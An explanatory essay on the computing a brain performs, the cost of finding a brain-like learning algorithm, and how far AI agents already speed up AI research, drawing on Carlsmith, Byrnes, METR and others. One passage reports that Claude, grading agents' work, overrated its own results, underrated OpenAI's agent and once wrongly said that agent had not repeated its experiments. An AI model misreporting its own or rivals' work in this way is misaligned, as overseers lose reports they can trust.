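People learn to model almost any system they have to deal with, from a childhood's worth of experience and with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. A learning algorithm with general modelling ability must therefore exist. A common estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Several language models have taken far more than that to train, which suggests that machines don't lack raw computing power. The brain is weaker evidence about how hard its algorithm is to find, how efficiently chips could run it, and how much of the work evolution did in advance.

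### From brains to machines

A brain is a physical system, and scientists know of nothing in it that a computer couldn't imitate in principle. A computer that imitated the relevant processes closely enough would learn as people do. Solomonoff induction gives no such assurance, because no computer can run it.

However, simulating a brain "closely enough" could take a great deal of computation. Simulating every molecule would certainly be close enough, but no computer could do it. How much computation a machine would need depends on how much of the biological detail matters.

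### How much computing a brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. A single H100, the processor used in the Slowrun, can do about 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision.

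Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting the brain's signals. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), his summary of the work, gives about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Computing the effect of each spike at a synapse takes about one operation in a simple model, but Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron should fire adds a similar amount. He expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, but considers it a significant source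 of uncertainty.

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second could replace the retina. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it does much more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computing, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20.

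The laws of physics require at least 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. The brain is probably far below this limit, since it uses much of its energy to move signals along nerve fibres, which involves no calculation.

These estimates all depend on guesses about which details matter. One group needed a deep network to reproduce the behaviour of a single simulated neuron, and using such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor. They could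 observe every transistor, but the methods still didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith was more convinced by the arguments that less computing would be enough than by the arguments that more is needed. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

### A lifetime of computation

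A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. Training Chinchilla took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 60% of the brain's total, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, which is 20 times the brain's total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is among the largest public estimates, but developers rarely publish such figures now, and newer models may have used more. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

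| Brain's computing, FLOP/s | Total over 10^9 seconds, FLOP | Grok 4's training compute, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

A large developer could already afford as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, for any estimate in the range that Carlsmith considers plausible. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay discussed below, estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would cost roughly $700,000.

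*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that, besides performing operations, a brain moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes in and out of memory over 30 years, about one byte for each operation. A brain can do this because its synapses both store information and calculate with it. A graphics processor has to fetch data from separate memory, and it can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. An H100 would need about 32 years for 10^24 operations but about 9,500 years to fetch 10^24 bytes. With 100,000 H100s, the fetching would take only about five weeks. If many copies of the system could learn in parallel from the same stored weights, each fetch would serve all of them, so the system would need fewer fetches per copy.

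Communication between distant parts of the brain could be another bottleneck. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimated that signals in the brain cross between 18 trillion and 640 trillion connections a second. The best supercomputer on the relevant benchmark at the time managed 23 trillion, so on this measure the brain was between about equal to it and 30 times as powerful. But most connections in a brain are short, so if each chip simulated a compact block of tissue, the traffic between chips might be about a thousandth of the total.

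Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used the lifetime sum in a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She multiplied the brain's 10^24 FLOP by about 1,000 to allow for the inefficiency of human designs, but gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast, arguing that companies could already have afforded such a training run and none had produced a transformative system.

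Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain works in order to make future AI safe, replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that companies can't train an algorithm nobody has discovered, so its absence is weak evidence of what it would cost. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. He estimates that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain, so the conversion to FLOP already includes the inefficiency of chips. (His figure now looks too high, since an H100 draws about 700 watts.) His argument is a good reply to a general penalty for human designs, but it doesn't address the specific problem of fetching data. Even with the penalty of 1,000, the lifetime total is no longer out of reach, because 10^27 FLOP is only twice the estimate for training Grok 4.

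### Byrnes's case for a cheap algorithm

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. He locates it mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm from random starting values. Some experiments support this. In 2000, neuroscientists reported that when they rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that area developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does.

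Byrnes also points out that people didn't evolve to found companies or build rockets, but learned to do both with the same brain design. People also don't learn only by imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created one together. Byrnes argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do this. A commenter cites a partial counterexample from 2017, in which simulated agents that had to cooperate invented simple codes with something like a grammar.

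He expects a system with such an algorithm to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. With GPT-4 as the reference, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fiftieth of the lifetime sum. Ten H100s could do this in under a month. He also suggests that a single gaming card might be enough, though training could take many months. At the speed he quotes for a leading card of early 2023, 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take more than seven years, but such cards are several times faster at lower precision.

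Byrnes made the underlying calculation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The guess covers running a trained system, and assumes that researchers have spent about three years making the algorithm efficient.

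Byrnes starts with the lower end of Carlsmith's range, about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide this by perhaps 100, because running an algorithm directly takes far less computing than simulating the hardware it runs on. For example, the Super Nintendo games console ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to imitate it perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes doesn't justify the specific factor of 100. He treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit.

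For memory, he estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes and hold 100 times as much general knowledge as any person, so a person's general knowledge would take up one gigabyte. The parts of the cortex that store such knowledge make up about a tenth of the whole, which brings the total to 10 gigabytes, or only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

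In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew thousands of books almost word for word. He also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right, much as Solomonoff's predictor does. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he thinks these extra hypotheses matter for fewer than one in a hundred of the brain's signals. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory.

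Commenters on the 2023 post raised the more basic objection that the card reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers, whereas most possible connections between neurons don't exist. One commenter calculated that imitating the brain's wiring on such hardware would take 10^17 FLOP/s if the program processed the missing connections too, or about 100 cards if it fetched only the real ones. On this view, compressing the brain's knowledge into ten gigabytes wouldn't help, because compressed information takes more computing to use. Byrnes answers that GPT-3 seems to get at least as much thinking out of each operation as the brain's language areas do, so the brain's many synapses are probably not there to save computing.

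### Would the first version be cheap?

Byrnes's estimates describe a mature algorithm. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that developers will first get an inefficient version, perhaps one that needs 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match the best experts. They would run it on their largest clusters, where it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. They might also combine it with language models or train it on human text, which would make early versions useful sooner and progress more gradual.

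The reply cites DeepMind's Go programs, whose progress suggests that going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best professional takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. The commenter expects general ability to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in compute around the level of top experts. At that rate, a similar improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

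Byrnes thinks the hard part is getting a new kind of algorithm to do anything impressive at all. After that, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He asks what could delay it longer, since more neurons, higher speed and better motivation would all be easy to add. A commenter answers that algorithmic efficiency could, and notes that the idea behind language models also fits into a short guide, but making them work well took years.

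Finding the algorithm could take many experiments too. A thousand full-length trials of 10^24 FLOP each would take 10^27 FLOP and cost about $700 million at the price above. Byrnes expects researchers to need only one or two full-length runs, preceded by many small ones. However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so researchers relying on small experiments could overlook or underrate the right algorithm.

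Language models may also be the first to find a better learning algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain research tools like search engines, not become independent researchers. He argued that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite enormous effort. Seventeen months later, as Williams reported, Alpöge proved the hypothesis while working with Claude. This weakens the comparison with search engines, though it doesn't show that language models can find a new learning algorithm.

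Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that a new kind of algorithm may not change the pace of progress much. Laboratories have little reason to switch while language models still improve with scale, and if those gains stopped, they would try the alternatives already available. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, but a successor could use data centres that already exist.

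### What evolution contributed

The million-fold figure for the data gap includes only what a person takes in after birth. If evolution gave the brain much of its knowledge, the full learning process took hundreds of millions of years, and copying the brain's algorithm without that inherited knowledge would give disappointing results.

The human genome is too small to pass on anything like the weights of a pretrained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms and so holds two bits. That comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is less than 400 million 16-bit parameters take up. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the sequence, or 75 megabytes, and this has to specify the whole body. Naming the target of a single synapse among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list for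 10^14 synapses would be some 600,000 times the size of the genome.

But a short rule can specify many connections, such as one linking every cell of one type to nearby cells of another. Anthony Zador and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small network can generate the weights of a much larger one, which then does well on a task before any training. Animals can also have skills with little or no training, as when a foal walks within hours of birth.

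Seventy-five megabytes would hold nearly two million lines of program code, while a working program for training a small transformer takes a few hundred. The genome is therefore too small to hold a large store of facts, but large enough to specify a learning system far more elaborate than any that engineers use today. Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* add that some of the algorithm may depend on the machinery of the cell rather than on genes, which would make it harder to work out from the genome.

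Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a tighter limit on how much genetic change made human intelligence possible. The genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Recording the position and content of each difference takes about ten bits, or roughly 40 megabytes in total. About half of the changes happened on the human side, and if a tenth of those matter, the relevant ones take up about two megabytes. This estimate is rough because it leaves out longer insertions and duplications. Human brains are also about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. The small genetic difference and the larger brain both fit the idea that evolution mostly enlarged a learning algorithm that other apes already had, though that algorithm could itself be complicated.

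Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, thinks much of the inherited design lies in what the brain learns to predict and what it finds rewarding. Most language models start with the single objective of predicting the next token, but Marblestone argued in a December 2025 interview with Patel that evolution may have built many specific objectives into the brain, some of which switch on at particular stages of development. For example, a simple inborn circuit could react to small things that scuttle. The cortex would learn to predict that reaction, and could then extend it to a picture of a spider or the word "spider". Each circuit would take little space in the genome but direct a great deal of learning.

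There is some anatomical support for this. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of more than three million human brain cells, and found particularly diverse cell types in the older regions beneath the cortex. A collection of special-purpose circuits would need many more types of cell than a uniform learning system. If Marblestone is right, copying the cortex alone would miss part of what makes human learning efficient, and researchers might have to find hundreds of reward functions. But they could also design their own, because a machine doesn't need the objectives that helped our ancestors find food or mates.

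### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra also estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution from the first nervous systems. If 10^21 animals with neurons are alive at any time, most of them tiny worms, and each nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s, together they do 10^25 FLOP/s. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which people usually round to 10^41. The rounded figure is 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4.

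This sum counts every animal's nervous system as part of one search for intelligence, although most worms lived and died for reasons that had little to do with learning. Natural selection also passes on only a little information from each life. Researchers can search more efficiently, because gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after every batch of data and engineers can copy features of a brain without evolving them again.

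The figure could also be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments, which could exceed that needed for the nervous systems. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that luck might also have played a part. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, any intelligent observers will find that it evolved on theirs. So 10^41 FLOP is a rough estimate of the computation required for a very wasteful search, not a minimum or a guaranteed maximum.

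### What recent neuroscience adds

Maps of brain wiring have improved quickly. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses, along with recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect. A human brain is about a million times as large as this sample.

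A wiring map can be enough to explain a small circuit. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and set its unknown values by training it to detect motion. The activity of its simulated neurons then matched results from 26 earlier studies. But the training used ordinary gradient descent. A wiring map shows the outcome of development and learning, but not the rule that produced it.

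Standard training relies on backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through a network to calculate how each weight affected the loss. Neuroscientists have long doubted that neurons can do this exactly, because a synapse seems to have access only to local signals. William Wright and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that, in the motor cortex of mice learning a task, a single neuron used more than one rule for changing its synapses. Synapses on some of the neuron's branches grew stronger when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on other branches grew stronger when they were active at the same time as the neuron itself. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, a single event can change synapses that were active several seconds earlier, which could help explain how people learn from one example.

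No learning rule derived from the brain is yet known to have beaten backpropagation in training a leading model. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically plausible alternatives. The methods coped with handwritten digits but did much worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues made progress in 2025 with predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of another and adjusts its weights using local errors. They trained networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple image tasks. SpikingBrain, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Chinese researchers released the same year, uses units that send spikes, but its developers started from the weights of an ordinary language model and trained it further with standard gradient methods.

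One explanation is that the cortex and current AI models already have much in common. Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, writes that "ML models have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly surpassing it, which could mean they all share a bottleneck. Another commenter, who has built models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, also thinks the cortex and the transformer do much the same thing, and suspects that the main difference between brains and AI models lies in the regions below the cortex.

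The difference could also lie in how developers train networks. By the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, more than a person would hear and read in 100 million years. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that the brain learns well because it is much larger than its data seems to justify, and because it makes large changes in response to a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences. Laboratories could test this with existing tools. The experiments by Kim and colleagues offer limited support. Larger networks did learn more from a fixed amount of text, but the total saving in data was only about fivefold.

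## The people, money and experiments needed to find a better algorithm

Small improvements to a known training method take little effort. In one public contest, each 1% gain has taken about two days of work. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a new kind of learning algorithm, because nobody knows how many ideas would fail first or how large the experiments would have to be. AI systems now do much of the routine research at leading laboratories, but in published experiments, language-model agents have mostly tuned known methods.

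### What a 1% improvement costs

In July 2026 METR estimated how much work had gone into the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code. These estimates were lower than the contributors' own, and after a correction they came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounded up to $2,500.

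The correction is based on only six records, and its margin of error runs from 11 to 26 hours. The estimate also leaves out time that wasn't spent on any single record. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each and more than double the estimated time per record.

Early in the contest, each 1% improvement cost only about $200 because contestants could copy published methods. From January 2025 most changes were original, and the cost per 1% stayed roughly level while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

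The cost of each 1% improvement must rise at some point. If it stayed level, a tenfold gain would take ln 10 / ln 1.01, or about 231 improvements, because their effects multiply, and would cost about $580,000. A millionfold gain would take 1,389 improvements and cost about $3.5 million. That is 22,000 hours of work, which 300 researchers could do in two weeks. Leading laboratories employ more people than that and have seen nothing like a millionfold gain every two weeks. METR measured the cost only while training speed doubled, and doubts that it would stay level over a wider range.

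A long series of small gains might also never lead to a new kind of algorithm. The speedrun fixes the data and the target loss, and no single change since January 2025 has saved more than 8%. A new kind of algorithm would probably start out slower than a transformer that dozens of people have tuned, so it would not set a record.

The transformer is a better guide to the cost of a large advance. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced it. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP and would have cost about $15 at 2025 prices. The whole project cost far more because it involved many earlier runs and drew on several years of other people's work. A fair estimate of the discovery's cost would also include the work of other groups that spent those years on ideas that failed.

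The cost of the search depends heavily on how rare good ideas are and whether small tests can identify them, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good, and a small test of each costs $13,000, including two weeks of a researcher's time and $1,000 of computing. Testing a thousand ideas costs $13 million, and full-length trials of the ten most promising add $7 million, at the earlier estimate of $700,000 each. If only one idea in 100,000 is good, the small tests alone cost $1.3 billion. If one in a thousand is good but small tests can't identify it, all thousand need full-length trials, which cost $700 million.

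### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Economists describe diminishing returns to research with a parameter called r. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating it in 2024. In its simplest form, the relationship is

A = k × E^r

where A is the efficiency of the software, E is all the research effort so far and k is a constant. Each doubling of total effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Estimates for particular kinds of software include about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, both with wide margins of error.

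METR estimates that speedrun contestants had put in about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000, by April 2026. The table starts from that total and shows what further gains would cost.

| Assumption | Cost of a tenfold gain | Cost of a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 for every 1% | $580,000 | $3.5 million |
| r = 1.4 | $1.0 million | $4.8 billion |
| r = 1 | $2.3 million | $250 billion |
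| r = 0.8 | $4.2 million | $7.9 trillion |

The dollar figures are too low because $250,000 doesn't cover the published research that contestants copied, but comparing the rows is still useful. The highest cost is only seven times the lowest for a tenfold gain, but more than two million times the lowest for a millionfold gain. We can't determine which row is right from evidence of a twofold speedup.

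The value of r matters even more once AI systems do the research. If they do all of it, and each doubling of efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many of them, progress speeds up when r = 1.4 and slows down when r = 0.8. With r = 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the one before, which the larger workforce finishes in 82% of the time the previous doubling took. With r = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and 19% more time.

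### Can more researchers replace computing power?

That calculation assumes a larger workforce doesn't need more chips for its experiments, but experiments are expensive. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training runs of the models it released.

A standard formula from economics describes how far labour can stand in for compute:

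Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of labour and C is the compute for experiments, all relative to today's levels. If compute stays fixed and ρ is -1, unlimited labour can at most double the pace. The limit is 4 times today's pace when ρ is -0.5, and 32 times when it is -0.2. As ρ approaches zero, the limit disappears and the pace grows with the square root of labour. Above zero, labour can replace compute more easily.

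Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reported the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 - ρ), which is 1 in the square-root case. When they counted all research compute alike, the elasticity was about 2.6, so extra researchers could largely make up for missing chips. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so the same chips allow fewer of them each year. The elasticity fell to about zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra compute. Data from four companies aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

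Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that the limit is probably far off, because a larger or smarter workforce could choose experiments more carefully, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones early. The history of pretraining offers some support. Also in 2025, Peter Barnett examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. But the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling every year.

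The latest estimates use the pace of progress to infer how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that AI has doubled the overall rate at which a laboratory's models improve. Part of that rate comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Under the square-root rule, this would take four to nine times as much labour. She settles on about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a 12-fold speedup, which is close to her figure. But the square-root rule is an assumption. If progress grew with the cube root of labour instead, the same progress would take 8 to 27 times as much labour.

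Besides compute, the time researchers spend on work other than coding could also be a bottleneck. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if this work takes half their time, and every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double their output.

With r = 1.4, the square-root rule reverses the earlier conclusion, and progress slows down. Doubling the AI workforce with the same chips multiplies research input by only 1.41, while the next doubling of efficiency requires 1.64 times as much input as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 16% longer than the one before.

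### Agents in the speedrun

METR also tested how far AI agents could get on the speedrun on their own. It started six models from the March 2026 record. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days.

METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have made as much progress as the agent. At $2,500 for each 1%, an agent with a horizon of $3,300 has found about 1.3% after spending that much. The agent is better value than people only for budgets below its horizon.

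The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a total gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people could find a 1% gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

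The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted roughly 70% of them. He liked one that made the program load text faster, which GPT-5.5 had found by studying how long each training step took. But GPT-5.5 also produced about 650 versions of the program that differed mostly in their combinations of a few settings. Some other changes would work only in this contest, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target.

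Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing and had set 25 records between them. One of them said that ideas were the limiting factor. This suggests that good judgement can replace a lot of compute, at least when an experiment takes less than two minutes. METR's software also gave the agents constant access to 32 processors, which probably encouraged waste.

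Prime Intellect gave agents from OpenAI and Anthropic more freedom and more computing. Over two weeks in May, the agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 processors and beat the human record by 2%. At $2 an hour, that comes to $28,000, or $14,000 for each 1%. The comparison with METR's $2,500 is rough, because the two contests measure different things and the agents had already set records that people then beat.

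In one round of the experiment, the agents had to come up with new ideas and weren't allowed to recombine methods from papers, the public leaderboard or their own earlier runs. They proposed many ideas, but couldn't get any to beat the baseline. In the other rounds, their best results combined methods people had published, some during the contest. Claude learned of one important method, Contra-Muon, only because its handlers had to restart it and it looked at recent submissions again.

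The agents also tended to test new optimisers badly. They sometimes changed an optimiser without adjusting the learning rate to suit it, then dropped it when the result was poor. A good new algorithm could easily fail such a test. The agents also rarely removed old components. In one later clean-up, removing harmful ones and readjusting some settings saved about 20 steps. People stepped in about 100 times during the two weeks, though often just to check on progress.

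### A learning rule found by machine

DeepMind has had more success with a system built specifically to search for learning rules. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. In reinforcement learning, people normally design the rule that determines how an agent changes after it receives a reward. Here a second neural network supplied the rule, and the researchers trained it as follows:

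1. Many agents play different games. The rule network receives each agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for its future behaviour and predictions.
2. Each agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
3. After several such updates, the program calculates how a small change in the rule network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the rule network to raise them.

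The agents also output some predictions to which nobody had assigned a meaning, and the rule network had to find a use for them.

A rule that the system discovered on 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games. It also beat MuZero, one of DeepMind's strongest earlier methods, on 16 games that the search had not used. A second rule, discovered on 103 games and other environments, did even better on several further tests.

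The first search ran on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips for 64 hours, and the second on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Based on the chips' top speed, the searches used at most about 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% to 5% of the compute used to train Chinchilla. At the price used above, the searches would cost roughly $10,000 and $19,000, not counting earlier attempts.

This is the clearest case so far of a machine finding a general learning rule that outperforms those designed by people. But people chose the networks, the games and the form of the rule, and the agents still learned by gradient descent. Agents that use the new rule also need far more practice than a human player, because the search rewarded high scores rather than quick learning. Researchers could instead reward rules that let agents master a new game within a few hundred moves. That would be closer to a search for general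 modelling ability, though it would need many varied games.

### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed outside look at a leading laboratory comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone.

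Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4-fold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

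Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its own research AI performs. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. None of the work was fully autonomous. To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and messages, and Claude investigated how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In September Anthropic proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

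A model that grades work by copies of itself may be too generous. Prime Intellect noticed that Claude overrated its own results and underrated those of OpenAI's agent, and once wrongly reported that the other agent had not repeated its experiments. But a bias that stayed the same from February to August wouldn't explain such a large rise.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. No group worked without AI, so the experiment measured only the newer model's advantage over the older one.

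Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that benchmark results overstate the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. AI could still speed up research a lot, since researchers can hand over many short tasks, but the gap makes it less likely that AI systems can carry out long research projects on their own.

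OpenAI's training results suggest that its progress has sped up as well. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The loss was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), an improvement that would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

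A faster fall in loss could come from larger training runs, better data or better algorithms, and the loss figures alone don't show how much each contributed. The figures also measure only how well the models predict code.

### New algorithms or better tuning?

The speedrun experiments suggest that language-model agents mainly tune and combine methods that people have already found. This fits a pattern METR has proposed, in which agents quickly find the improvements they can and then gain little from further spending. If that pattern holds, running more agents for longer wouldn't produce a new kind of algorithm.

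But the agents in those experiments are already out of date. GPT-5.5, one of the best performers, made almost no progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra has since mastered them. Models' judgement about research may be improving more slowly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that METR rated the evaluations designed by some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while models' designs a year earlier were clearly below it. Nobody seems to have repeated Prime Intellect's round of new ideas with the latest models. Doing so would be a cheap and informative test.

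AI systems have found new algorithms in other fields, such as algorithms for solving 3-SAT. A mathematical proof can establish that such an algorithm works. Learning algorithms are harder to judge because their value depends on what real data are like, so they need to be tested in experiments.

Simpler search programs have also found whole learning methods. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google started with only basic mathematical operations, combined them at random and kept the programs that learned best. Their main result was a method people already knew, small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and the search had to test an enormous number of candidates on tiny image tasks to find it.

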